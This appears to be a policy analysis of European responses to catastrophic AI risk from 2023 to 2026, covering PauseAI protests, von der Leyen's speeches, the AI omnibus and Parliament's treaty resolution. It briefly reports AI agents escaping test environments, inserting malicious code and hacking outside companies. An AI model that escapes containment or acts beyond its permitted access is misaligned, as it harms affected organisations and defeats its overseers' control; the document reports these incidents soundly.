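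On the Monday, PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament with Ondřej Kolář, a Czech centre-right member, as co-host. Eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended. Russell told them, "We are on a trajectory towards a loss of control". He also said that most experts put the chance of human extinction at between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wide range of expert opinion, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about most experts.

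Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, asked the members to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. He called the AI Act important but said that nobody had designed it for the existential risk from a race between developers. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes four of the members present:

- Kolář thanked Fournes for "sharing the worries I have" and warned that something terrible might happen if lawmakers did not regulate the pace of development.
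- Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, said that political momentum was gathering "towards a moratorium on AI development". She wanted to work with the companies' chief executives on a framework.
- Brando Benifei, the AI Act's co-rapporteur, called loss of control a real threat and said, "We need to deal with the risk." He also warned of job losses.
- Victor Negrescu, a Romanian social democrat and vice-president of the Parliament, said that AI needed a global approach and that the EU could still influence how others governed it.

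Bricmont came closest to PauseAI's position, but the group's leaders say she also asked for more public support. The other three statements are compatible with ordinary regulation, and none of the four is a promise to propose or vote for a pause. Benifei made the most practical suggestion. According to PauseAI's leaders, he proposed extending the code of practice towards conditional limits on developing models beyond certain capability thresholds. Since companies set their own thresholds under the code, the effect would depend on who set the new ones.

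That afternoon about 100 people demonstrated on Place du Luxembourg, outside the Parliament. PauseAI had promised the movement's "biggest ever protest" in its invitation, *PauseCon Brussels 2025*. Some 80 people had come for PauseCon and may have made up most of the crowd. PauseAI had no Belgian chapter at the time; participants founded one in the following weeks.

The other protests with published numbers were also small. PauseAI counted about 25 people in Amsterdam in December 2025. Outside the EU, PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 people at a London march it organised with other groups, including Pull the Plug, which is concerned with the existing harms of AI. Pause IA held demonstrations in three French cities at the same time, as part of a campaign about jobs.

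| Date | Place | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft's office | 5 |
| 13 December 2025 | Amsterdam | About 25 |
| 23 February 2026 | Brussels, Place du Luxembourg | About 100 |
| 28 February 2026 | London | More than 300, about half from Pull the Plug |

The first figure comes from a journalist and the rest from the organisers. By Tilly's four measures, the 2026 Brussels protest did well on unity and commitment, and Russell's presence helped with worthiness. It was weakest on numbers, because a hundred people from many countries give a member of the Parliament very little evidence of what voters at home think.

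### From sympathetic words to votes

The main source for the lawmakers' remarks is PauseAI's account of its own event, and an organiser has an incentive to lead with the friendliest ones. The audience was also unrepresentative, since lawmakers who thought the subject far-fetched could stay away.

At least one member, Benifei, needed no persuading. He had already signed the lawmakers' reply to FLI in 2023 and the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Fortune (2025) also reported that he was among the lawmakers who feared the EU would weaken its AI rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Russell did not depend on PauseAI for publicity either, since Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, had covered his warning about extinction five days before the conference.

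One month after PauseAI's visit, the Parliament's next major decision on AI instead favoured giving companies more time. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that by 5 March its shadow rapporteurs for the AI omnibus were seeking to delay some of the Act's rules. On 26 March the full Parliament adopted its position on the omnibus by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). The vote is an imperfect test of the conference's influence, because a member could want more time for makers of hiring software and also want to halt the training of the most powerful models.

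Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, later alarmed members of several parties. Agence Europe reported that they considered the EU's rules inadequate for such models. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat, questioned whether the EU had the money and skills to develop its own models for protection. PauseAI expects shocks like this to make its demand for a pause more popular, but they can also strengthen the case for building more AI in Europe.

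### ASML and Europe's leverage over chips

At the February conference, Fournes argued that Europe could press for a treaty even if the United States refused to take part. The most advanced AI chips depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, with optics from the German company Carl Zeiss. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print tiny circuits on silicon.

The Amsterdam protesters had turned this into a demand on ASML and the Dutch government. They wanted ASML to supply only customers that commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept checks by an independent commission and require the same of their own business customers. The last condition is essential because ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, not to AI developers. TSMC makes chips for designers such as Nvidia, which supplies the companies that run data centres. Each company would have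 to pass the conditions on, and inspectors would still have to check how the chips were being used.

PauseAI has two precedents. ASML already withholds machines from China and Russia on security grounds, so governments do restrict this trade. *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, summarises a Bloomberg report that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could remotely shut down its machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

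However, both measures would also limit the supply of chips for other uses, because the same machine can print chips for phones and for AI. Neither measure would affect the chips that developers already own, which they could use for years. Cutting off ASML's machines would therefore slow the growth of computing power, but halting training would also require inspections of data centres.

The politics would be even harder. The Netherlands would have to apply its export controls to companies in friendly countries. The US government could retaliate, not least because ASML makes the light source for these machines in San Diego. ASML itself wants lighter regulation. In July 2025, it was among the companies whose executives urged the EU to delay its AI rules, according to AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). In May 2026, ASML (2026) joined six other technology companies in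 asking governments to protect Europe's competitiveness.

In the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory argued that ASML should sell its best machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Their main target was Elon Musk's planned chip venture, Terafab. In a reply in a Dutch technology magazine, *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, van Gerven (2026) agreed that their concerns were justified but argued that only international agreements could restrain AI.

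PauseAI also wants an international agreement, and the chip supply could help to enforce one. Using the chip supply to secure that agreement is much harder, because the Dutch would have to bear the cost before other governments had promised anything. Fournes pointed to the Paris climate agreement and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as frameworks that made progress despite American resistance or absence. But one country's emissions cuts help even if others do nothing, whereas a single well-equipped developer outside an AI treaty could still build the system it was meant to prevent. The GDPR spread because companies wanted European customers, and a laboratory can train a model without having any.

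### WeMove Europe takes up the demand

In August 2026 WeMove Europe, a much larger campaign group, partnered with PauseAI on a petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), after reports that a Meta model had hacked a real company. The petition called on the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause on dangerous AI systems until their developers could prove to independent evaluators that the systems were safe. It proposed that a global oversight committee work on the pause while governments drafted a treaty.

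WeMove Europe, which usually campaigns on matters such as heating bills, clean air, toxic shark meat and a planned octopus farm, has a community of more than 700,000 people. This gave PauseAI access to an audience it could not easily reach alone. PauseAI's own petition before the AI summit in India had 1,000 signatures on 12 February, according to PauseAI's *Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026). If only 1% of WeMove's community signed the August petition, it would have seven times as many.

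In January, WeMove Europe (2026) had already petitioned against weakening the EU's rules for large technology companies, telling decision-makers to "protect people, not billionaires". Its August petition presented the pause in the same terms. It also asks for stronger data protection, legal liability for AI companies and technology that serves the common good, but does not mention extinction. These broad demands probably make the petition easier to sign, but they also make a signature harder to interpret, since someone may have signed out of anger at technology companies without wanting to stop the training of new models.

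The petition overstates its case in two places. It claims that nobody checks AI companies' work before release, although the code of practice normally requires its signatories to use outside evaluators. It also claims that people who build AI have called on governments to slow the race, apparently referring to a statement by AI companies' staff in July. Fortune (2026) reported that the staff asked Washington to support international work on tools that would let the world "pace" development, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the statement's signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause".

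WeMove does have access to the Commission. In October it met a senior official who, by its account, had put its supporters' postcards on her office walls, though the postcards were about data centres.

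## Von der Leyen's speeches on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Ursula von der Leyen has headed the Commission since 2019. Her State of the Union address, given to the Parliament in September of most years, sets out what the Commission plans to do next. In the 2023 address she quoted a warning about human extinction, and in the 2026 address she backed a call for the leading AI laboratories to slow down. Few politicians could do more for the safety organisations, since EU laws normally start with a Commission proposal. But she did not propose a new law on catastrophic risk in either address.

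### The extinction statement and the 2023 address

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

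In its pause letter ten weeks earlier, FLI had asked laboratories to stop a particular activity for at least six months. The new statement made no request that specific, so the head of a laboratory could sign it without promising to change anything. Von der Leyen could also quote it without taking a position on a pause, which the AI Act's two rapporteurs had declined to endorse in April.

On 13 September von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, read the whole sentence to the Parliament and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. She then proposed a global framework with three parts:

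- **Guardrails:** the Parliament and the Council should adopt the AI Act as soon as possible and begin to apply it.
- **Governance:** the EU should build a single system of supervision at home and help to create a global panel on AI's risks and benefits.
- **Guiding innovation:** AI start-ups would be able to train models on Europe's public supercomputers, and companies would follow the Act's principles voluntarily before it came into force.

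Little of this follows from a warning about extinction. The third part would help more companies train models, and von der Leyen attached no safety conditions to it in the address. She did not mention loss of control or foundation models, although the rules for those models were then among the main disputes in the trilogue.

The proposed panel had the clearest connection to the warning. Von der Leyen modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists assess published research for governments. She wanted it to include both technology companies and independent experts. Climate scientists can measure temperatures without oil companies' permission, but AI companies hold much of the evidence about the most advanced models, so a panel would know less without their help. However, the companies would also be judging the danger of their own products.

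Bodies of this kind appeared later. Governments meeting in Britain in November 2023 commissioned the international report that Bengio leads, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The Commission led neither project, and other governments had their own reasons to want scientific advice.

### Pessimism, regulatory capture and the trilogue

The trade association DigitalEurope complained that von der Leyen was too pessimistic about AI. The complaint is fairer to the quotation than to the rest of the passage, in which she predicted that AI would improve healthcare, raise productivity and help to address climate change. But the association had reason to worry about the tone, because negotiators will find it harder to argue that a technology's developers need no binding rules if the president of the Commission compares it to nuclear war.

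Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules they are regulated by. On this view, executives who warn of extinction draw attention away from the harm their products already do. They also present themselves as the only people who understand the danger, and may end up with rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

The last part of the charge, that companies wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors, fits the European record poorly. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all argued for lighter duties on developers. The charge that executives gained authority from their warnings is stronger, because von der Leyen followed the quotation by offering technology companies a seat on her panel and setting out a plan for voluntary commitments.

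There is no good evidence that the address changed the Commission's position in the trilogue. Von der Leyen asked the negotiators only to move quickly. The compromise the Commission drafted later that year was weaker than the Parliament's text. If officials had been guided by the extinction warning, they could have supported outside testing before release, which FLI was asking for at the time.

The Commission had moved a long way since its 2021 draft. The Parliament's vote in June 2023 explains the shift at least as well as von der Leyen's address does, because the Commission needed a text that both the Parliament and the Council could accept. Someone may have used her words in a closed meeting to defend binding duties, but the records of trilogues are sparse and would probably not show it.

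### The 2025 forecast and the scientists' letter

In May 2025 von der Leyen cited AI as an example of how quickly the assumptions behind a seven-year EU budget can go out of date. She told a conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, AI had seemed likely to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that the Commission now expected this in 2026.

That November, a group of scientists published an open letter asking her to retract the forecast. They objected that it relied on statements by technology executives, including Amodei and Altman, whose companies benefit when investors and governments believe such systems are close.

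AI has since advanced fast enough to make her forecast look better than the letter suggested. The complaint about her sources is harder to dismiss. A forecast from an interested party may prove roughly right, but a government that can't check it can't tell it from a sales pitch. The Commission's own research centre could have published an estimate with its reasoning and margin of error.

In her 2025 State of the Union address, von der Leyen called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence" and promoted large computing centres called gigafactories. Catastrophic risk was not her main theme on AI that year.

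### Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026

Executives' statements became more important the following year. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow their release of increasingly powerful tools (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He wanted to give control mechanisms time to catch up, according to *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק* (אדלסון, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. He pointed to recursive self-improvement and to the OpenAI agents that had broken into a major platform. He also admitted that Anthropic had experienced similar incidents and that Iranian and Houthi users had asked its model Claude for help developing weapons.

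Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that Amodei asked rival laboratories to improve their models' capabilities more slowly and let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He also asked them to seek an exemption from American antitrust law, which competitors may break by agreeing to hold back their products. Stanciuc credits Amodei with the phrase "pace the frontier", although AI companies' staff had already used the word "pace" in their July statement.

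Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei the same day. BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), a Reuters explainer, says the laboratory heads called for a pause, but Stanciuc reports that Amodei asked for slower progress. The difference matters for enforcement because an inspector with enough access could tell whether a training run had stopped, whereas nobody has agreed how fast a model's abilities should be allowed to improve or how to measure the rate.

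Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed on 15 September, arguing that competition already gives laboratories an incentive to build safely. The same day, Martin suggested in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the US-based Council on Foreign Relations, that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Each company would have to trust that its rivals were slowing down too.

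### The 2026 address

Von der Leyen spoke on 16 September, four days after the essay. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes her language as unusually stark. She warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of increasing danger from self-improving models. To support these warnings, she cited incidents from that summer in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code.

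Von der Leyen based her conclusion on what AI companies were saying. She told members that the chief executives of the most advanced companies were saying it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", and added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." The executives were less united than she implied, since Zuckerberg had rejected the idea the day before.

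Von der Leyen then promised to invite the main AI laboratories to discuss how the EU could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place". She also planned to work with Canada, Britain and other partners on model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security.

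*Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026), a report in the German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung, contrasted her position with that of Donald Trump, who had been cool towards the executives' warnings. She had less to lose from a slower race than he did. "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology", she told the Parliament, arguing that Europe could still get the greatest value from it. Her economic plans focused on using AI in health, transport, farming, manufacturing, defence and space. Slower frontier development would give European companies in these fields more time to adapt to each new model, but it would be less welcome to European developers such as Mistral AI that still hope to catch up.

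Her plans for children's use of social media were far stricter. According to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the address, the EU Kids Act would reverse the burden of proof by requiring platforms to prove they were safe for children. The Commission adopted the proposal the day after the address. CeSIA and PauseAI want the same principle for the most advanced AI models, but von der Leyen offered the developers of those models a discussion. Safety would be much harder to define and prove for a frontier model than for a teenager's social media account. Still, the principle's novelty can't have been the obstacle, because she accepted it for social media.

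### What the laboratories and the Commission could discuss

Stanciuc noted that von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. By early December, neither the Commission nor the laboratories seem to have announced that it had happened.

At such a meeting, the Commission could explain which kinds of coordination between laboratories it would accept, such as sharing safety test results or agreeing on a danger level at which everyone would stop. The EU treaties restrict agreements between companies that limit technical development, and the Commission enforces this rule. An American exemption would therefore not fully protect laboratories that agreed to slow down and also did business in Europe.

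The Commission could also use its existing powers to press the companies that signed the code of practice to set stricter and more uniform risk tiers, though the AI Act doesn't let it limit the pace of research.

The AI Office did question OpenAI and Anthropic in October, but that was supervision, which is different from a discussion about pace.

A few days after her address, von der Leyen went further and signed the international call for mandatory testing before release. The call was closer to what FLI had demanded in 2023 than anything she said in either of her State of the Union addresses. The Parliament debated AI risk in October.

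On 13 November the EU's national leaders met in Dublin for the EU's first summit on AI, according to Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, briefed them. Hinton had signed the extinction statement, while Mensch's company had lobbied against binding rules for its models in 2023, so the leaders probably heard two very different accounts. Von der Leyen called AI a turning point that the EU had to get right, according to Teraz.sk's *Von der Leyenová* (2026). The gigafactory plan had stalled by then, and the leaders divided their attention between economic policy and safety.

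### Responses from safety and digital rights campaigners

Three of the people who responded to Soares and Jahangir thought the 2026 address fell short, for different reasons. Risto Uuk of FLI, the most positive of the three, found von der Leyen "unusually direct" about hacking, autonomous agents and self-improving systems. But he thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems and a credible plan for a system that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control.

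The last item is the most demanding because the code leaves each company to judge its own model. An official who doubts that judgement has no agreed standard to cite.

Cori Crider, director of the Future of Tech Institute, was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". She also criticised the EU for acting as if it had to advance through the big technology companies while acknowledging that it needed its own infrastructure. Her objection does not depend on whether a slowdown is a good idea. A company that describes the danger and names the remedy has a large say in what counts as a solution, and in his essay Amodei left the speed of development mainly to agreements between the laboratories.

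Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, referring to the lobbying over the AI omnibus, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission worked with the technology industry to deregulate. The omnibus delayed protections for people such as job applicants ranked by AI systems, but it left the duties for general-purpose models in force, so his criticism applies less directly to catastrophic risk.

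Nicole Lemke of interface, a European think tank, saw the invitation to the laboratories as a sign that Europe wanted to govern frontier AI, but warned that people gain the expertise to evaluate advanced systems partly by working at the frontier. If Europe gives up on building frontier models, it may also struggle to find people who can judge whether models built elsewhere are safe.

### The developers' word in both addresses

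Von der Leyen's request to the companies changed between the two addresses, but her way of justifying concern did not.

| | September 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People she cited | Developers, academics and other experts | Chief executives of the most advanced companies |
| Danger | Human extinction | Hacking, escaped agents and self-improving models |
| AI Act | Adopt it quickly | A crucial guardrail |
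| International work | A global panel and minimum standards | Cooperation with Canada, Britain and others on testing and early warning |
| Role for companies | Follow the Act's principles early | Discuss how the EU can support a slower pace |

Politicians have a reason to cite AI developers, whose warnings seem more credible than a campaigner's because they appear to go against the developers' own interests. But a leading company may also gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, and executives can change their minds when competition or investors require it. A policy that relies on their agreement becomes hard to defend once they withdraw it. In 2026 von der Leyen also had evidence from the summer's incidents, which would have supported a call for stricter oversight even without warnings from chief executives.

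Von der Leyen's speeches are weak evidence that European advocates influenced her. An American advocacy organisation wrote the sentence she quoted in 2023, and she introduced it as the view of developers and experts. Her key phrase in 2026 came from the head of a laboratory. She credited neither FLI nor PauseAI, although both had called for a pause more than three years earlier.

Advocates may still have had an indirect influence. Their campaigns kept the idea of a slowdown in public debate, so members of the Parliament already knew the argument when the executives took it up. Someone may also have briefed von der Leyen's office, which her speeches would be unlikely to reveal. Stronger evidence would be a draft or meeting record showing that one of these organisations supplied a passage before Amodei published his essay.

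### The advisers' statement of November 2026

On 16 November the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its independent ethics group gave it a basis for action that did not depend on the executives. In a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argued that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" and that safety and security must be "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. They also urged the EU not to weaken its existing laws under external pressure.

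The advisers said that lower-risk applications could advance more quickly, while uses that were high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. This is more precise than "pace the frontier" because it ties speed to the consequences of a mistake. It also gives weight to irreversible harm, which the Act's definition of systemic risk does not. However, it is easier to apply to a hospital's use of AI than to a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it for its own researchers, because no outside customer needs permission to deploy it.

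The advisers also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them. They called for continuous monitoring, incident reporting and learning from near misses, though Article 55 of the Act may not require companies to report near misses. Their advice doesn't bind the Commission, and its value will depend on money and staff.

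## What Parliament and national governments did with the argument

When the Commission's advisers urged it in November 2026 not to weaken EU laws, the EU had already passed a law postponing a large part of the AI Act. Yet members of the Parliament from several parties were by then calling for an international treaty to restrain the most powerful AI systems, which is still only a request.

### The call to stop the clock

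In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted to suspend the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and complained that EU rules were unclear and overlapping. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, had called in June for a pause because the technical standards were not ready. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause.

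The lack of harmonised standards was a good argument for delaying the high-risk rules. Without standards, a recruitment firm has to work out for itself how accurate or well documented its hiring tool must be, and an inspector may disagree.

The argument was weaker for general-purpose models. When the executives wrote, the code of practice was late too, and the duties were due to begin within a month. But the code appeared a week later, and the Commission could not enforce the duties for another year, so developers already had time to adjust.

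Safety organisations opposed a delay. Risto Uuk of FLI wrote an article against it with Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the Act in the Parliament as an adviser to Brando Benifei. People worried about catastrophe cared most about the duties for models. A two-year suspension would have lasted until August 2027, so the AI Office would have had no duties to enforce against OpenAI or Anthropic when their models broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026.

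### What the omnibus delayed

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. In it, the Commission accepted the case for delaying the high-risk rules but did not propose suspending the duties for general-purpose models.

The Parliament put up little resistance. Its first draft report made only minor changes to the proposal, and Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* commented that the Parliament had been "more incisive in the past". On 18 March 2026 the two responsible committees backed the delay by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*.

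Negotiators reached a deal in May. According to the Parliament's announcement of the deal, they wanted to adopt the law before the high-risk rules began to apply on 2 August. They adopted it on 8 July. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

| Rules | Original start | Start under the omnibus |
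|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as recruitment and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on "nudifying" tools and on using AI to create child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

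The omnibus therefore did not change the main EU rules on catastrophic risk. The Commission had never proposed to delay them, so this is not good evidence that the safety organisations' campaign worked.

The delay is still somewhat relevant to large-scale harm. The high-risk list includes systems that help run electricity and water supplies, and their failure could cause a disaster. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* (2026) records a grace period for several design requirements, including Article 12 on automatic record-keeping and Article 14 on human oversight. Until December 2027, the AI Act will not require providers of systems that control part of a power grid to meet these requirements, although other safety laws may apply.

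The omnibus clarifies which AI systems only the AI Office may supervise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including artificial intelligence authority governance* (2026). This could help with supervising the largest developers. The Commission had proposed that the office alone supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. If one office examines both the system and its model, a company can't give different regulators different accounts of the same danger. But this also means more work for an office that had 36 people evaluating models in July.

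The Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. In March, 569 members had supported its negotiating position and 23 had abstained. The fall in support does not show that members had become more worried about AI. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the liberal group Renew Europe and two far-right groups thought the simplification did not go far enough. The Greens and The Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and saw no need to reopen the Act, though they welcomed the ban on nudifying tools.

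### The withdrawal of the liability directive

The Commission also abandoned the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It announced the withdrawal on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit.

In a fault-based claim, the injured person must usually prove that a company did something wrong and that this caused the harm. Both are difficult to prove when the evidence is inside a company's computers. The directive would have allowed courts to order the provider of a high-risk system to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, to presume that the company's fault led to the system's harmful output. For example, an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool could have asked for the provider's test results.

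In 2026, members of the Parliament called for the directive to be revived. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told them on 22 October that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council", meaning the national governments, and that no agreement had been in sight (Soares 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

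The revised directive applies from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person does not have to prove fault but must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, with some help from the courts in difficult cases. Benifei objected that fines under the AI Act punish a company without compensating its victims. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, saying that nobody would call the charger innovative and that its manufacturer would have to pay.

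FLI had asked for liability in its 2023 pause letter, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Liability works best for harm a company can afford to pay for. A developer that caused a pandemic would go bankrupt long before compensating everyone, so the threat of a larger bill would not make it more careful. The directive's disclosure rules also covered only high-risk systems, and might not have helped a company whose computers were attacked by a general-purpose model during a test. The directive's withdrawal was therefore a greater loss for people with ordinary injuries than for efforts to prevent catastrophe.

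### The debate of 22 October 2026

Síkela spoke in a debate on global AI governance, held in Strasbourg five weeks after von der Leyen had backed a slowdown. Soares found broad support for international cooperation, including with the United States and China. Several members compared the possible dangers of AI to those of nuclear weapons.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, made the most ambitious proposal, a "strategic AI restraint treaty" modelled on earlier arms control agreements. He wanted binding rules that covered both the United States and China, and suggested building them on the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 countries began that process in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The code gives Lagodinsky an agreed text to start from, but China is not in the G7 and would have to accept rules that its rivals had drafted.

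Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), proposed an international inspection system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also wanted mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market, notification of incidents, and liability. These proposals were close to FLI's position in 2023 and stricter than the AI Act.

Alexandra Geese, another German Green, warned that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to Dario Amodei's September essay, which von der Leyen had echoed in her address. Geese also cited former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had warned that financial incentives lead companies to avoid oversight. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, also rejected self-regulation and called for a global forum of the major technological powers. He criticised both the withdrawal of the liability directive and the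 proposals to make it easier to train AI on personal data.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, answered that the Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers were falling behind. She argued that Europe could shape global rules only if it also led in building the technology. Lagodinsky replied that AI agents had escaped their testing environments and that their hacking skills were growing.

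Kokalari has a point about bargaining power, because the United States and China have less reason to listen to a region without frontier models of its own. But her argument supports investment more clearly than it supports lighter rules. The delayed rules on recruitment and border control mostly affect companies that apply AI, so relaxing them does little to help a European laboratory train a better model. The EU can also influence foreign developers through access to its market, as the AI Act already does.

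The dispute did not follow party lines exactly. Voss and Kokalari belong to the same group, yet he wanted compulsory tests and she warned against more regulation. Michael McNamara of Renew Europe, who had steered the omnibus through the Parliament with Kokalari, argued in the debate that Europe had to talk to China even if the two disagreed. His two positions are compatible, because a member can think that the rules for hiring software are premature and still want a treaty on models that might help someone build a weapon.

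A treaty is also easier to support than a domestic law. If the United States and China accepted the same limits, European companies would not lose ground to American and Chinese competitors. No company has to pay for a treaty until governments agree on one, whereas the AI Act imposes costs on businesses that can complain to their governments now.

### The resolution of 12 November 2026

Three weeks later, the Parliament adopted a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

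The resolution is about the effect of AI on the EU's own institutions. Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek EPP member, wrote the first version for the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee. Only two of the 23 numbered paragraphs in his draft of March 2026 concern a global treaty. Five mention a proposed "AI observatory", a unit of parliamentary staff that would analyse AI for the committees. Much of the rest is about elections, oversight of AI in public administration and possible changes to the EU treaties.

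In one of the two paragraphs, Kefalogiannis argued that the scale, speed and cross-border effects of AI made it a global challenge, and that governments should therefore negotiate a treaty in good time, as they had needed to do for nuclear technology in the mid-twentieth century. In the other, he called for further consideration of a global framework to prevent "systemic risks". He used that term differently from the AI Act, giving job losses and chatbots that invent facts as examples. The draft mentions neither loss of control nor weapons made with AI.

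In April, members of national parliaments discussed a possible AI convention at the committee's invitation (European Parliament's *Interparliamentary Committee Meeting on the institutional aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The committee had approved the report by 13 October, when the Greek news site Cretalive covered the vote. By November, the comparison with nuclear technology had become a call for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The summer's incidents may explain the stronger wording, since they happened between the two versions.

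In the final text, as summarised in EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026), safeguards must develop alongside AI, but "without unnecessarily hampering innovation or competitiveness". Both Voss and Kokalari could cite this qualification in support of their positions.

The comparison with non-proliferation is also difficult because the 1968 treaty sets unequal rules. Five states may keep nuclear weapons while promising to negotiate disarmament, and the other members promise never to acquire them. Inspectors check that those other members do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Applied literally to AI, the same arrangement might let the United States and China keep their most powerful models while Europe gave up building such models. The same resolution calls for "strategic autonomy" in AI, so its supporters probably had in mind common limits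 and inspections for everyone.

### Computing capacity and safety in Dublin

The EU's national leaders met in Dublin the day after the vote. They discussed safety alongside economic policy, including how Europe could build more computing capacity after its plan for gigafactories had stalled.

Governments can already support computing capacity through measures such as subsidies, land and electricity connections. The leaders had no draft safety treaty to discuss, but they could do more about the AI Office's resources, since national governments must agree on the EU's next long-term budget. Extra money for evaluators would support the stronger enforcement that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain requested from the leaders that month, and would not require American or Chinese consent.

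### Which acts bind anyone

The Parliament's clearest vote for a binding international agreement on AI was for a different treaty, the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. On 11 March 2026 it approved the EU's participation by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit how capable a model may become.

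| Act | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the liability directive, 2025 | Ends the proposal; a new one would have to come from the Commission |
| Approval of the Council of Europe convention, March 2026 | Lets the EU join a binding treaty on rights and democracy |
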